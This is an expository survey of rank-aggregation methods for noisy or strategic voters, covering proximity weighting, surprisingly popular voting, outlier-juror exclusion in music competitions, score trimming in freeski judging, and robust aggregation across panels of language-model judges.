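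Andrew Mao, Ariel Procaccia and Yiling Chen published the most widely used ballots of this kind in 2013. They hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. In the dots task, workers ordered four pictures by the number of dots in them. In the puzzle task, they ordered four positions of the 8-puzzle, a sliding-tile puzzle on a three-by-three grid, by the number of moves needed to solve them.

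As Procaccia and colleagues describe, each task came in four levels of difficulty. The dots task gets harder as the numbers of dots get closer together, and the puzzle task gets harder as all four positions move away from the solution. Each level has 40 sets of ballots, each from about 20 voters. The average ballot's error rose with difficulty almost identically in the two tasks.

Forty sets of 20 make 800 ballots, so the dots tasks that Xue and colleagues analysed, with roughly 800 workers each, are probably the same data pooled. A filter had nothing to correct in the pooled ballots, but it might in a single set of 20. The table shows how many of the six pairs the majority in such a set would get wrong on average if the ballots followed a Mallows model matched to the workers' accuracy in the pooled data. Workers ordered 59% of pairs correctly in the hardest task and 71% in the easiest.

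| Voters | Hardest dots task | Easiest dots task |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| 20 | 1.3 | 0.3 |

These new calculations treat all workers as equally good. They indicate that small groups make enough mistakes for a better method to show an improvement.

### A rule that knows how wrong the voters are

Procaccia and colleagues used both datasets to test their error-correcting rule, which treats every ranking within a given average distance t of the ballots as a possible true order and returns a ranking close to all of them. The rule was significantly more accurate on both tasks than each of the eleven other rules they tested, including plurality, Borda, Kemeny and Copeland. It removes no voters and gives them all the same weight.

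But the other rules used only the ballots, while this one also received t, which Procaccia and colleagues set to the ballots' actual average distance from the true order. They acknowledge that this is somewhat optimistic. In the seven-ballot example, with five votes for A, B, C, D and two for B, C, D, A, the average distance is 6/7, or 0.86, if the majority is right. Only A, B, C, D lies that close to the ballots, so the rule correctly returns it. If the dissenters are right, the average distance is 15/7, or 2.14. Six rankings are then possible true orders, and the rule returns B, A, C, D, which is 2 pairs from the truth, while Kemeny's result is 3 pairs away. The ballots are the same in both cases, and the rule does better because t contains information about whether the majority is wrong.

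Procaccia and colleagues therefore also tested values of t below and above the true one at one of the harder levels. The lowest was the smallest average distance that any ranking has to the ballots, so only a Kemeny consensus qualified. The highest was as far above the true value as the lowest was below it. The rule still beat the others when t was too high, but not reliably when t was too low. An organiser who has run similar tasks before could probably estimate t well enough, but one with only a single new set of ballots would have to guess.

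Meir and colleagues tested the rule without using the true order to choose t. They set t to a fraction of the largest distance between any two submitted ballots, and found it was not obvious which fraction to use. Proximity weights improved the rule at almost every value they tried.

Procaccia and colleagues find it thought-provoking that rules built on probabilistic models did worse, since crowdsourcing errors are plausibly independent. Their explanation is that real errors almost never follow the exact distribution such a model assumes.

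### What proximity weights added

Meir and colleagues tested weighting on the same dots and puzzle ballots. They also collected their own dataset, in which people estimated the heights of buildings from pictures, and turned the estimates into rankings. They repeatedly drew small groups of voters from each dataset and compared weighted with unweighted aggregates of each group's ballots.

They report two different scores, and the percentages are not comparable. In the preprint, 0% is the error with equal weights and −100% is the error with weights based on each voter's true accuracy. In the later papers the score is

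(new error − old error) / (new error + old error)

where the old error is that of equal weights. A score of −20% corresponds to about a third fewer errors, −6% to 11% fewer and −1% to 2% fewer. These conversions are approximate, because Meir and colleagues note that the score and the average error can disagree when some groups of ballots are much harder than others.

The table gives the later score for Borda with ten voters and four items. It lists the dots tasks from hardest (smallest difference in dots) to easiest, and the puzzles from easiest to hardest.

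| Task | Proximity weights | Proximity, iterated | MAS | EXP | TOP2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dots 3 | −1% | +1% | +2% | +2% | +7% |
| Dots 5 | −1% | −1% | +4% | +1% | +9% |
| Dots 7 | −3% | −2% | +5% | +1% | +13% |
| Dots 9 | −6% | −10% | −1% | −3% | +7% |
| Puzzles 5 | −2% | −2% | +8% | +1% | +1% |
| Puzzles 7 | −15% | −20% | −18% | −10% | −7% |
| Puzzles 9 | −5% | −1% | +14% | +6% | +48% |
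| Puzzles 11 | −3% | −3% | +3% | 0% | +6% |

Proximity weighting reduced the error in all eight tasks, though usually only slightly. The gain grew as the dots tasks got easier, as the disparity theorem predicts. A worker whose error rate is ten percentage points higher than another's has an expected disparity 1.8 points higher when the average worker gets 41% of pairs wrong, and 4.2 points higher when the average worker gets 29% wrong. The weights therefore follow accuracy more closely on easier tasks. The gain showed no such trend in the puzzles.

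Adding voters would reduce errors more than improving the weights. By the calculation above, going from 10 to 20 voters removes about a quarter of the errors in the hardest dots task and more than half in the easiest. The weights removed about 2% and 11% of the errors in those tasks, respectively.

The other three methods also work from the distances between ballots. MAS, by Braylan and Lease, fits a statistical model to all the distances at once. EXP and TOP2, by Kawase, Kuroki and Miyauchi, look for a core of good workers by searching for a group that agrees unusually closely. Of the approaches compared here, relying on such a core is the closest to filtering. TOP2 did worse than equal weights in seven of the eight tasks. In the second-hardest puzzle task, its score of +48% corresponds to almost three times as many errors.

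TOP2 searches for a few good voters, so it does well when most of the others are guessing. It was the best of the five methods in the simulation in which 20% of voters were good and 80% were barely better than random, scoring −24% against −4% for proximity weighting. Its failure on the dots and puzzles suggests that those workers were not divided so sharply, and that most voters outside the core still had useful information.

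### The gain depends on the voting rule

Meir and colleagues found that simple rules gained more from the weights than Kemeny did, as in their simulations. For three of the real datasets, they report scores under Borda, Copeland's rule and plurality, which ranks items by how many voters put them first.

| Task | Plurality | Borda | Copeland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buildings | −6% | 0% | −27% |
| Dots 3 | −2% | −1% | 0% |
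| Puzzles 5 | −3% | −2% | −19% |

The large gains for Copeland probably come from breaking ties. With ten voters who each have a 59% chance of ordering a pair correctly, the vote splits five to five 21% of the time, and Copeland's rule then gets no information about that pair. Unequal weights break nearly all such ties, and they do so correctly more often than not if they reflect accuracy. In Dots 3, the hardest dots task, the weights carry almost no information, so they break ties no better than a coin toss. An organiser could avoid many of these ties by using an odd number of voters.

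On the real rankings, weighting by disparity was also more accurate than weighting by distance to the aggregate, especially under plurality. The iterated version helped further in Dots 9 and Puzzles 7, where one round had already helped most, but it turned a tiny gain into a tiny loss in Dots 3.

### Keeping a single voter

The most extreme filter keeps only one voter. Meir and colleagues tried this in the comparison where the most trusted voter's ballot beat an unweighted Kemeny consensus of all voters.

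The choice of the voter with the highest weight depends on all the ballots. This voter has the lowest disparity, which means their ballot has the smallest total distance to all the others. Kemeny applies the same test to every possible order instead of only the submitted ballots. If someone submitted the Kemeny ranking and no other ranking ties with it, the two methods return the same answer, as they do in the earlier five-ballot example. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about whether the other voters were worth keeping.

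Meir and colleagues report results for this kind of selection on two tasks without rankings. In one, ten translators each put 400 Japanese sentences into English, and choosing the translation most similar to the rest instead of one at random scored −4%. In the other, volunteers traced an outline on electron microscope images of cells, and the same method scored −43%, or about 60% fewer errors. But proximity weights scored only −2%, or about 4% fewer errors, when the outlines were combined by a majority vote on each pixel, which already limits the influence of atypical volunteers.

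### The same weights on yes-or-no questions

Kurvers and colleagues found that people who agree more with others tend to be more accurate in yes-or-no decisions, as long as most answers are right. They did not test whether using this pattern improves an aggregate. Meir and colleagues tested this with 15 questions per group of voters and the preprint's score. The table reverses that score, so 100% is the full improvement from knowing everyone's true accuracy, and a negative figure means more errors than with equal weights.

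| Questions | Voters | Weights from distance to the aggregate | Proximity weights | Proximity, iterated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Golden Gate images | 15 | 51% | 65% | 77% |
| Forecasts, group 1 | 30 | 2.5% | 9.7% | 11.7% |
| Forecasts, group 2 | 30 | 0.6% | 2.2% | 5.5% |
| Forecasts, group 3 | 30 | 2.0% | 7.0% | 11.0% |
| Forecasts, group 4 | 30 | 3.1% | 14.1% | 18.8% |
| Dots, two choices | 30 | −0.6% | 1.5% | −0.4% |

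In the first task people labelled images. In the forecasts they predicted whether certain events would happen, and the four groups differed in how the researchers paid them and what feedback they received. The dots questions resembled the ranking task but offered only two choices.

Proximity weighting achieved most of the possible gain on the images, where an earlier test with ten voters found the unweighted majority wrong only 10% of the time. It achieved much less on the forecasts and almost nothing on the dots, where the majority was wrong about a third of the time. As in the simulations, the method helped least where the majority was most often wrong.

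Forecasters may also agree for reasons unrelated to accuracy, such as following the same news. In three of the four forecasting groups, a method based on the covariances between workers recovered more of the possible gain than any version of proximity weighting, up to 30.5% in group 4. Iterative belief propagation did badly on the dots, as it had in small simulated groups, and increased the error by 62% of the possible gain.

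All of these tests keep every voter except those whom the algorithm judged worse than chance, who got a weight of zero.

### Answers that are more popular than expected

None of these methods can help when most voters make the same mistake, because the experts are then the outliers. Asking voters how accurate they are does not solve this, because it often leads to poor results, as Meir and colleagues note.

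In 2017, Dražen Prelec and colleagues proposed also asking each voter to predict how others will answer. The answer that turns out more common than predicted wins. They called the method "surprisingly popular". In the earlier Philadelphia example, it picked "no", although 60% of the crowd said yes.

To see why this works, suppose 90% of people would say yes if Philadelphia were the capital, and 60% would say yes if it were not. Voters know both figures but not whether Philadelphia is the capital, so any sensible prediction of the yes share lies between 60% and 90%, and so does the average prediction. If the true answer is no, the actual yes share is 60%, which is below the average prediction, so "no" is more popular than predicted. If the true answer is yes, the actual share is 90%, which is above the average prediction, so "yes" is more popular than predicted. The method picks the right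 answer in both cases, even though "no" gets only 40% of the votes when it is right. The argument requires each answer to be more common when it is right than when it is wrong, and voters to have a fair idea of how common it would be in each case.

Hosseini, Mandal and Puhan (2024), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of SP Voting with Partial Preferences*, give the general formula, which also covers more than two answers:

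score of answer a = f(a) × [the sum of g(b | a)/g(a | b) over all answers b, including a itself]

Here f(a) is the share of voters who chose a, and g(b | a) is the share of the vote that those voters expect b to receive. In the Philadelphia example, yes-voters expect 10% of voters to say no, and no-voters expect 60% to say yes. The score of "yes" is 0.6 × (1 + 0.1/0.6) = 0.7, and the score of "no" is 0.4 × (1 + 0.6/0.1) = 2.8.

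With only two answers, a wins exactly when f(a) × g(b | a) is larger than f(b) × g(a | b). Suppose each voter predicts only which answer the majority will choose, and g(b | a) is the share of a's voters who predict b. Then f(a) × g(b | a) is the share of all voters who chose a but expected b to win. The method therefore ignores everyone who expects to be in the majority, and compares the number of people who vote a and expect to be outvoted with the number who vote b and expect to be outvoted. In effect this is the opposite of the usual filter, because it keeps the voters who expect to be outliers.

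Suppose 16 people compare two countries, and 11 of them rank X above Y. One of the 11 expects most people to disagree, while three of the five who rank Y first expect to be outvoted. If only the votes of people who expect to be in the minority count, Y wins by three to one. Removing the five dissenters would instead leave a unanimous vote for X. But the three-to-one result depends on four people, so it is less stable than a majority of 16. If only one of the five had expected to be outvoted, the two countries would have tied.

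### The price when the majority is right

The method also overrules some correct majorities. The table gives new calculations of how often each method is right in the two worlds above, assuming yes-voters always predict 90% yes and no-voters 60%.

| Method and voters | True answer is no (60% say yes) | True answer is yes (90% say yes) |
|---|---|---|
| Majority, 10 voters | 27% | 100% |
| Surprisingly popular, 10 voters | 95% | 74% |
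| Majority, 100 voters | 2% | 100% |
| Surprisingly popular, 100 voters | 100% | 93% |

With these predictions, "yes" wins only if more than 86% of the voters choose it. Ten voters often fall short of that by chance even when "yes" is correct. With ten voters and both worlds equally likely, surprisingly popular voting is right about 84% of the time and majority voting about 63%. If the majority is usually right, as it was in the dots tasks, majority voting does better. Adding voters makes surprisingly popular voting more accurate in both worlds, but it makes a misled majority more likely to be wrong.

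The predictions need not be very accurate, and experts can badly underestimate how common a mistake is without changing the result. If 60% of voters say yes and the yes-voters expect 90% to say yes, the method still picks "no" unless the no-voters expect fewer than 15% to say yes.

### Countries, films and paintings

Many items can be ordered in too many ways for anyone to predict the share of votes each order would get. In 2021, Hosseini, Shah and colleagues instead asked each voter for a full ranking as a vote and a prediction of the majority ranking, then applied the method to every pair of items. Hosseini and colleagues explain in the 2024 paper that this worked for a small number of items but is too demanding for voters when the list is long.

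In the 2024 experiment, Hosseini and colleagues asked 432 people on Mechanical Turk to compare countries by population, films by lifetime box-office earnings and paintings by latest auction price. Each set had 36 items, and participants saw five at a time. The nine question formats differed in whether people named only the best item, picked the top few or ranked all five, and in how they predicted other participants' answers. One question asked which three of five films, among them *Titanic* and *Toy Story 3*, had earned the most, and then in what order other participants would rank them. Each question in each format received 16 answers.

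Two methods were compared for building a full ranking. *Partial-SP* applies the surprisingly popular method to each set of five items, then combines the resulting short rankings with an ordinary voting rule. *Aggregated-SP* combines the votes into scores for all 36 items, then uses the predictions to decide the order of each pair.

Both methods recovered the true rankings significantly better than Borda, Copeland and other classical rules that use only the votes. Hosseini and colleagues measured accuracy by Kendall tau distance and by Spearman's correlation, which compares the items' positions. The methods also worked when people picked only their top few items. This experiment neither removed voters nor weighted them by agreement. It shows that asking voters a second question can improve the aggregate more than switching among rules that use only the votes.

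Hosseini and colleagues chose their sets of five in a way that limits how close any method could come to the full true order. They took items six places apart in the true ranking, so one set held the items ranked 1, 7, 13, 19 and 25, and another held those ranked 7, 13, 19, 25 and 31. No set therefore contains both the largest country and the second largest. Even if every answer were perfect, Copeland's rule could sort the 36 items into six groups of six but would have no information for ordering the items within a group. If it broke the ties at random, about 45 of the 630 pairs would be wrong. This limit affects every method, so it doesn't favour surprisingly popular voting. But an organiser who doesn't know the true order could not choose sets this way, and sets of items closer together would be harder to rank.

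### Misled crowds and noisy crowds

Whether a filter removes an expert minority depends on why the majority is wrong. If most people hold the same false belief, as in the Philadelphia case, the filter removes the experts. If most people are nearly guessing, as in the simulation with 80% spammers, it would tend to keep the experts, though it would often make mistakes in a small group.

Hosseini and colleagues report that a concentric mixture of Mallows models, in which groups of voters share one central order but differ in how widely their ballots scatter around it, reproduces their participants' behaviour, including an expert minority. If that centre is the true order, the crowd was noisy rather than misled. Majority voting would then still find the right order given enough voters, and the advantage of surprisingly popular voting would come partly from having only 16 answers to each question.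 The experiment therefore doesn't show how often most of a real crowd makes the same mistake, as when most people name Philadelphia as the capital of Pennsylvania.

### Can predictions identify a grudge?

In the seven-ballot example, the ballots alone could not show whether the two dissenters knew something about A or had a grudge against it. Predictions might seem to solve this problem.

Five of the seven voters, or 71%, put A above B. If the two dissenters predict this share correctly, the method puts B above A whenever the other five expect more than 71% of voters to put A above B. That is reasonable if the dissenters are experts who know a relevant fact that the others have never heard. But two people with a grudge against A could make the same correct prediction, and the other five might overestimate their majority because they don't know about the grudge. The method would then put B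 above A for no good reason.

The two dissenters can do more by lying. If they claim to expect that everyone will put A first, they raise the average prediction, and A loses to B whenever the other five expect more than 60% of voters to put A first. The five could easily expect that, since the true share is 71%. Voters in this method can influence the result through both their ballots and their predictions. The theory behind surprisingly popular voting assumes that people report both honestly, which is more plausible for paid workers ordering countries than for judges with a favourite.

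## Competition juries that discard the outlying juror

Jurors usually know the voting rule, and some have a favourite. A juror who expects their favourite to lose an honest vote can rank its strongest rival last. Economists call this strategic voting, and the Borda count is especially vulnerable to it because a single ballot can lower a rival's score by so many points. Removing the juror who disagrees most with the rest could help by discarding the dishonest ballot or by deterring the juror from submitting it. But honest jurors with unusual opinions also risk removal, and they may hide those opinions to keep their votes.

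### A violin final with two favourites

In 2020 Krzysztof Kontek and Honorata Sosnowska proposed a Borda count that excludes outlying jurors. As Sosnowska (2022), in *Transformation into anti-manipulation method in voting. Changes in properties*, describes it, the method works as follows:

1. Each juror ranks all the contestants. With seven contestants, first place earns 7 points and last place 1.
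2. The organiser calculates each contestant's mean score, then adds up how far each juror's scores lie from these means.
3. The 20% of jurors with the largest totals, rounded down, lose their whole ballots.
4. The remaining ballots decide the ranking.

Discarding the outlying juror is filtering, except when jurors tie for exclusion. If three jurors tie for one exclusion, all three stay in, each with two thirds of a vote.

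The idea came out of the 2016 final of the Henryk Wieniawski Violin Competition in Poznań, where eleven jurors ranked seven violinists by Borda count. A Polish newspaper wrote of a "war of jurors". Seven jurors put violinist A first, and three of them (J4, J5 and J8) put B sixth. The other four put B first, and three of them put A fifth or sixth.

The table gives new calculations from the ballots, which Sosnowska and Zawiślak (2019), in *Differences Between Jurors in Classical Music Competitions*, list in full.

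| Ballots counted | A | B | C | D | E | F | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All eleven | 61 | 54 | 53 | 41 | 38 | 33 | 28 |
| Without J4 and J5 (the proposed rule) | 47 | 50 | 44 | 35 | 34 | 23 | 19 |
| Without J4 only | 54 | 52 | 50 | 36 | 37 | 27 | 24 |
| Without J3 and J4 (farthest by squared distance) | 52 | 45 | 45 | 32 | 31 | 26 | 21 |

Under the proposed rule, B overtakes A and the other five places stay the same. J4 and J5 each gave A five points more than B, so removing their scores turns A's 7-point lead into a 3-point deficit.

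The change of winner depends on details of the rule. If the organiser removes only the farthest juror, A still wins, and only D and E swap places. If the organiser squares the differences before summing them, J3 replaces J5 as the second-farthest juror, and A wins easily because J3 had put B first. Ranking jurors by disparity also puts J4 and J5 farthest out, but J5 disagrees with the other jurors on an average of 10.0 of the 21 pairs and J3 on 9.8. That gap of 0.2 pairs would decide the competition, because J5 supported A and J3 supported B. J8 scored A and B exactly as J4 and J5 did, but keeps a vote because the rest of J8's ballot is more ordinary.

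Kemeny consensus would put A first with or without J4 and J5. A beats every rival by at least seven votes to four, and five of the nine remaining jurors still prefer A to B.

There is no independent true order of the seven violinists. The method's proposers pointed out that the public and many experts had favoured B, but these are also opinions about the same performances. The final shows how far exclusion can move a result, but not whether the new result is more accurate.

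### Camps in the jury

Sosnowska and Zawiślak looked for groups of jurors who voted alike. They linked two jurors if the Kendall correlation between their ballots was above 0.5 or below −0.5. This correlation is the Kendall tau distance rescaled to run from 1 for identical ballots to −1 for reversed ones. In the Wieniawski final they found three such groups: J1, J4 and J8; J2, J3, J6 and J7; and J5, J9 and J11. The first two groups voted against each other. J4 and J7, for example, disagreed on 17 of the 21 pairs of finalists. In the finals of the 2010 and 2015 Chopin Piano Competitions, most jurors belonged to one connected group and no two jurors were strongly opposed.

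Sosnowska and Zawiślak conclude that the Wieniawski jury may have contained cliques. But jurors who share a taste in violin playing would produce the same pattern without coordinating.

Zawiślak-Sprysak and Zawiślak (2022), in *Generic Networks of Votings*, generated random juries from a range of models to find the model that best reproduced how the Wieniawski jurors grouped together. The best models had two camps with almost exactly reversed rankings. The fit is loose, because each simulated juror submits one of only two ballots, while the eleven real jurors submitted eleven different ones.

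How jurors are grouped affects who looks like an outlier. All four of B's supporters belonged to one group, so each made the others look less unusual. A's seven supporters were more scattered, and the rule removed two of them but none of B's.

### When more support makes a contestant lose

Under plain Borda, a juror who ranks a contestant higher can never make that contestant lose. Voting theorists call this property monotonicity, and Sosnowska shows with the Wieniawski ballots that juror exclusion lacks it.

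With exclusion, B wins the final by 50 points to 47. Suppose J5 had ranked B third instead of sixth and kept the other six violinists in the same order. J5's ballot would then be closer to the average, so the rule would remove J3 instead. The totals would lose J3's 7 points for B and 2 for A, and gain J5's 5 points for B and 7 for A. A would win by 52 to 48, so J5's higher ranking of B would cause B to lose.

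J5 would also have done better not to vote. Without J5, the two farthest of the ten jurors are J4 and J3, and J5's favourite, A, wins by 45 to 43 instead of losing. Sosnowska checks standard properties that the Borda count has and finds that juror exclusion lacks most of them. Organisers therefore have to decide whether discouraging strategic voting is worth losing those properties.

### Burying a rival

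A rank aggregation rule is strategyproof if no voter can bring the aggregate closer to their real preferences, in Kendall tau distance, by submitting a false ballot. In *The Impossibility of Strategyproof Rank Aggregation*, Lederer (2026) proves that with five or more items and an even number of voters, no strategyproof rule treats all voters alike and always ranks X above Y when every voter does. A similar result holds for four items when the number of voters is a multiple of four. Juror exclusion meets both conditions, so it cannot be strategyproof in these cases.

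Lederer also measures how much a voter can gain by lying. The gain is the number of pairs on which the aggregate matches the voter's real preferences after a lie, divided by the number after an honest vote. Under Kemeny, this ratio is at most the total number of pairs. Under Borda it has no limit, because a voter whose honest ballot leads to no matching pairs can get some by lying.

Discarding the outlying juror might still make lying less rewarding. Franaszek and Lewandowski (2025), in *Consensus Seeking*, analyse this as a game in which each juror cares only about who wins, knows the other ballots and picks the best reply to them. Their version of the rule excludes the one juror whose scores have the largest sum of squared differences from the mean scores, breaking ties at random.

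In the first example, five jurors rank four candidates, here called P, Q, R and S. Jurors 1 and 2 submit P, Q, R, S. Juror 3 submits P, Q, S, R, and juror 4 submits Q, P, R, S. Juror 5 agrees with juror 4 but may submit a false ranking.

| Rule and juror 5's ballot | P | Q | R | S | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Borda, honest (Q, P, R, S) | 18 | 17 | 9 | 6 | P wins |
| Plain Borda, false (Q, R, S, P) | 16 | 17 | 10 | 7 | Q wins |
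| One juror excluded, false (Q, R, S, P) | 15 | 13 | 7 | 5 | P wins |
| One juror excluded, honest (Q, P, R, S) | 14 | 14 | 8 | 4 | P and Q tie |

Under plain Borda, juror 5 makes Q the winner by ranking P last. If the organiser excludes the outlying juror, that ballot gets juror 5 excluded, and P wins. An honest ballot gives Q an even chance of winning, and no other ballot gives Q a better one, so the threat of exclusion removes juror 5's incentive to vote dishonestly.

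The same table shows a drawback of exclusion. When everyone is honest, plain Borda puts P first by 18 points to 17. Exclusion removes juror 3, one of P's three supporters, and leaves P and Q tied. Juror 3 agrees with jurors 1 and 2 about everything except the last two places, but looks like the outlier because nobody else ranks S above R, while jurors 4 and 5 share their unusual view that Q is better than P. If the true order is P, Q, R, S, then jurors 3, 4 and 5 each have exactly one pair wrong, and removing juror 3 turns a correct result into a tie for first place. The exclusion also benefits juror 5, who voted honestly.

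### When jurors' tastes differ

Franaszek and Lewandowski then keep four ballots fixed and change the fifth juror's true preferences. Two jurors prefer P, Q, R, S and two prefer Q, P, R, S. The table shows whether any juror can gain by lying when the others are honest.

| Fifth juror's real order | Plain Borda | One juror excluded |
|---|---|---|
| P, Q, R, S | A supporter of Q gains by putting P last | Nobody gains |
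| P, S, R, Q | Nobody gains | The fifth juror gains by submitting P, Q, R, S |
| R, P, Q, S | A supporter of Q gains by putting P last | The fifth juror gains by submitting P, Q, R, S |

In the first row the jurors' rankings are close together, and exclusion deters lying. In the second, the fifth juror honestly ranks Q last, which makes that juror the outlier. Once the ballot is excluded, P and Q tie at 14 points. If the juror dishonestly ranks Q second, the rule instead excludes a supporter of Q, and P wins by 15 to 13. Exclusion therefore gives the juror a reason to lie that plain Borda did not. It also hides the lie, because the false ballot matches two others exactly.

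In the third row, jurors can gain by lying under both rules, but plain Borda can lead to a much worse result. Franaszek and Lewandowski let jurors change their ballots one at a time, each to their own advantage, until nobody can gain by another change. Under plain Borda, one sequence of changes ends with R and S tied for first, although all five jurors think S is the worst candidate. The worst final result they found under exclusion is a three-way tie between P, Q and R.

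Jurors can also exploit exclusion by colluding. In the first row, the two supporters of Q can agree that one of them will submit an extreme ballot (R, S, Q, P) so that it is excluded. The other submits Q, R, S, P, which still counts because it is now only the second most unusual ballot. P and Q tie at 13, and Q's chance of winning rises from zero to one half. Franaszek and Lewandowski note that the scheme would fail if the organiser excluded two jurors, or everyone beyond a fixed distance.

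Franaszek and Lewandowski conclude that exclusion probably reduces misreporting when jurors' tastes are close and can increase it when tastes differ. They call this a hypothesis because it rests on a few examples with five jurors and four candidates. They recommend exclusion for classical music competitions, where they expect expert jurors to agree about most of what matters, and advise against it for contests of taste such as Eurovision. Contrary to that expectation, the expert jury in the Wieniawski final, a classical competition, split into opposing camps. The Chopin juries were more like the united ones for which they recommend exclusion, but a united jury also has fewer disputes for exclusion to settle.

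Kontek and Sosnowska tested how people respond to juror exclusion, with 85 economics students playing jurors. The instructions gave the students the right order of eight contestants and asked some of them to make the fourth-best one win. According to Sosnowska, manipulation was lowest under juror exclusion, below both plain Borda and a version that removes each contestant's highest and lowest scores. Because the students knew the right order, they made no honest mistakes, so the experiment can test whether exclusion discourages lying but not whether it removes the jurors with the worst judgement.

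Sosnowska reports that a 2021 Chopin competition for amateurs used the method. According to *Combating jurors' biases and manipulations in classical music competitions*, a grant summary from Poland's National Science Centre, a later version called Excluding Outlier Jurors was the official system at the 2023 Karol Szymanowski Competition in Katowice. The researchers' aims for further work include reducing the number of jurors the system wrongly flags as manipulators.

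### Trimming a score compared with dropping a juror

Many competitions trim scores rather than exclude jurors, dropping the highest and lowest score each contestant receives and averaging the rest. A juror who gives one contestant an extreme score loses only that score, so different jurors may decide different contestants' results. Excluding a juror removes all of that juror's scores, including the ones that are not extreme.

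Sosnowska gives an example with six jurors who score three contestants on a points scale. They do not submit Borda ballots.

| Contestant | Scores from jurors 1 to 6 | Total | Highest and lowest removed | Juror 3 removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V | 61, 61, 60, 60, 56, 57 | 355 | 238 | 295 |
| W | 54, 54, 61, 60, 62, 62 | 353 | 237 | 292 |
| T | 62, 62, 40, 58, 58, 58 | 338 | 236 | 298 |

V wins on the totals, but three ways of limiting outliers produce three different winners from the same scores. Removing juror 3, who is farthest from the average because of the 40 for T, lifts T from last to first. Trimming also removes the 40, but it removes one of T's two 62s as well, and V still wins. A third method, used in past Chopin competitions, pulls extreme scores in to a fixed distance from the contestant's mean. With a distance of 3 points, W wins.

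On the Wieniawski ballots, trimming one score at each end gives A 52 points, C 46 and B 45. A stays first, and B drops to third because trimming removes one of B's four top scores as well as one of the 2s.

Franaszek and Lewandowski compare juror exclusion with a similar method that removes only the score farthest from each candidate's mean. They use the jury whose fifth member prefers R, P, Q, S, and have one supporter of Q dishonestly put P last. Juror exclusion removes the dishonest juror's whole ballot, and P wins with 14 points to Q's 12. The other method removes that juror's 1 for P but keeps their 4 for Q. It also removes the fifth juror's honest 2 for Q, the score farthest from Q's mean, so P and Q tie at 14.

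Trimming also leaves a biased judge some influence. Suppose five judges give a performance 90, 91, 92, 93 and 94, and a sixth thinks it deserves 92. If the sixth judge submits 92, the trimmed average is 92. If the judge submits 99 instead, trimming removes the 99 but keeps the 94, and the average rises to 92.5. Without trimming, it would have risen to about 93.2. A score of 95 has the same effect as 99, so a judge can still gain by exaggerating a little but gains nothing more by exaggerating further.

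### Ski judges and their compatriots

It is hard to test whether trimming makes judges more honest in practice, because few competitions have switched between the two systems while keeping records of every score. In *Trimming of extreme votes and favoritism*, Krumer, Otto and Pawlowski (2026) found one in freeski halfpipe, an Olympic event in which skiers perform jumps and tricks in a large channel of snow. Each judge scores each run out of 100, and all the judges on a panel come from different countries.

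Until the 2018/19 season, five judges scored each run and the result was the average of their scores. From that season on, the international ski federation used six judges, or occasionally seven, and removed the highest and lowest scores. The published results show the judges' names and the removed scores crossed out, so anyone can see who gave each one.

Krumer and colleagues collected 29,383 scores from 73 competitions between the 2012/13 and 2023/24 seasons. They compared the score from a judge of the skier's own nationality with the other judges' scores for the same run, adjusting for how generous each judge was in each season. They used all submitted scores, including those later trimmed, so any change in the figures reflects a change in how the judges scored.

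| Competitions | Extra points for compatriots without trimming | With trimming |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.365 | 0.125 |
| Men's finals | 0.635 | 0.105 |
| Men's qualifications | 0.214 | 0.136 |
| Women's finals | 0.477 | 0.468 |
| Women's qualifications | 0.387 | −0.016 |

The bias fell by about two thirds overall. It had been only about a sixth of the typical spread between judges' scores for the same run. Averaged over five judges, it added less than a tenth of a point to a skier's result.

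Compatriot judges also gave the highest score on the panel less often after the change. Without favouritism, they would do so in 20% of runs on a panel of five and 16.7% on a panel of six. Before the change, the share was 28% for both men and women. Afterwards it was 19.4% for men, where the excess over the expected rate could be chance, and 21.2% for women, which was still significantly above the expected rate.

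The evidence that trimming caused the improvement is weaker than it appears from these figures. Across all the data, the bias was statistically significant before the change and not significant after it, but the drop of 0.240 points has a standard error of 0.168, so a 95% interval runs from a fall of about 0.57 points to a rise of about 0.09. The drop was clearest in men's finals, where it was significant at the 5% level, and almost zero in women's finals, where the stakes were just as high.

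The larger panel could also explain the drop in measured bias, because a sixth judge changes the average with which Krumer and colleagues compare the compatriot's score. They show that this could reduce the measured bias by at most 20%, whereas they observed a 66% reduction. A season after trimming began, the federation also introduced an automatic alert for large gaps between judges' scores, which could also have discouraged favouritism. Krumer and colleagues point out that the spread of scores within a run did not shrink afterwards. But they had no similar event that kept the old system for comparison, so they cannot rule out the effect of other changes in judging over those years.

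They suggest that reputation may explain the effect. Under trimming, a judge can still help a compatriot a little by giving a high score, but a crossed-out score in a public table looks like bias. If so, publishing the scores would be an important part of the remedy. Krumer and colleagues review two earlier laboratory experiments in which people divided a budget between projects. In one, more people reported their real preferences when the median decided the outcome than when the mean did. In the other, people misreported under every system, but the misreports were closer to their real preferences as trimming increased.

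The ski study does not test dropping a whole judge. A judge who gives compatriots an extra third of a point but scores everyone else normally would seldom be the farthest from the panel, so excluding the most outlying juror would usually miss this favouritism. Skiing has no correct score, so Krumer and colleagues measure bias by comparing a judge's scores with those of the other judges. A judge from the skier's country could be favouring a compatriot or could know the skier's tricks better than the others do, and if the gap between their scores shrank, the data would not distinguish the two explanations.

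## Panels of language-model judges

Researchers and companies now use language models to judge texts, such as summaries or chatbot answers, by scoring them or picking the better of two. One model's quirks can distort the result, so many evaluators use several models and average their scores or take a majority vote. Human raters have often labelled the same texts, so researchers can test whether limiting an outlier's influence brings the panel closer to human judgment. Most of these tests use scores or labels rather than rankings, so they provide only indirect evidence about Borda and Kemeny.

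### One broken judge

Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky (2026), in *ROPOLL*, treat a failing judge as contamination. They assume that a judge's score is usually the true score plus random error, but sometimes comes from a source that can produce any value. Real judges fail in this way when they refuse to answer or write a score in the wrong format, because the software that reads the answer may then record zeros. Among 13 open-weight models, such failures affected 0.59% of scores on one benchmark and 3.38% on another, and up to 33% of the smallest model's scores.

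If one of N judges makes an error of size E, the panel's average shifts by E/N. Adding judges reduces this shift, but the contamination model puts no limit on E, so a single judge can make the average arbitrarily wrong in a panel of any size.

Acharya and colleagues replace the average with the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the judges' scores. Among ways of combining scores, it is the closest counterpart of Kemeny consensus. The algorithm finds it by averaging the scores repeatedly, each time weighting every judge by the inverse of the distance between its scores and the current estimate. It removes no judges and computes new weights for each text, so a judge that fails on one text keeps its influence on the others.

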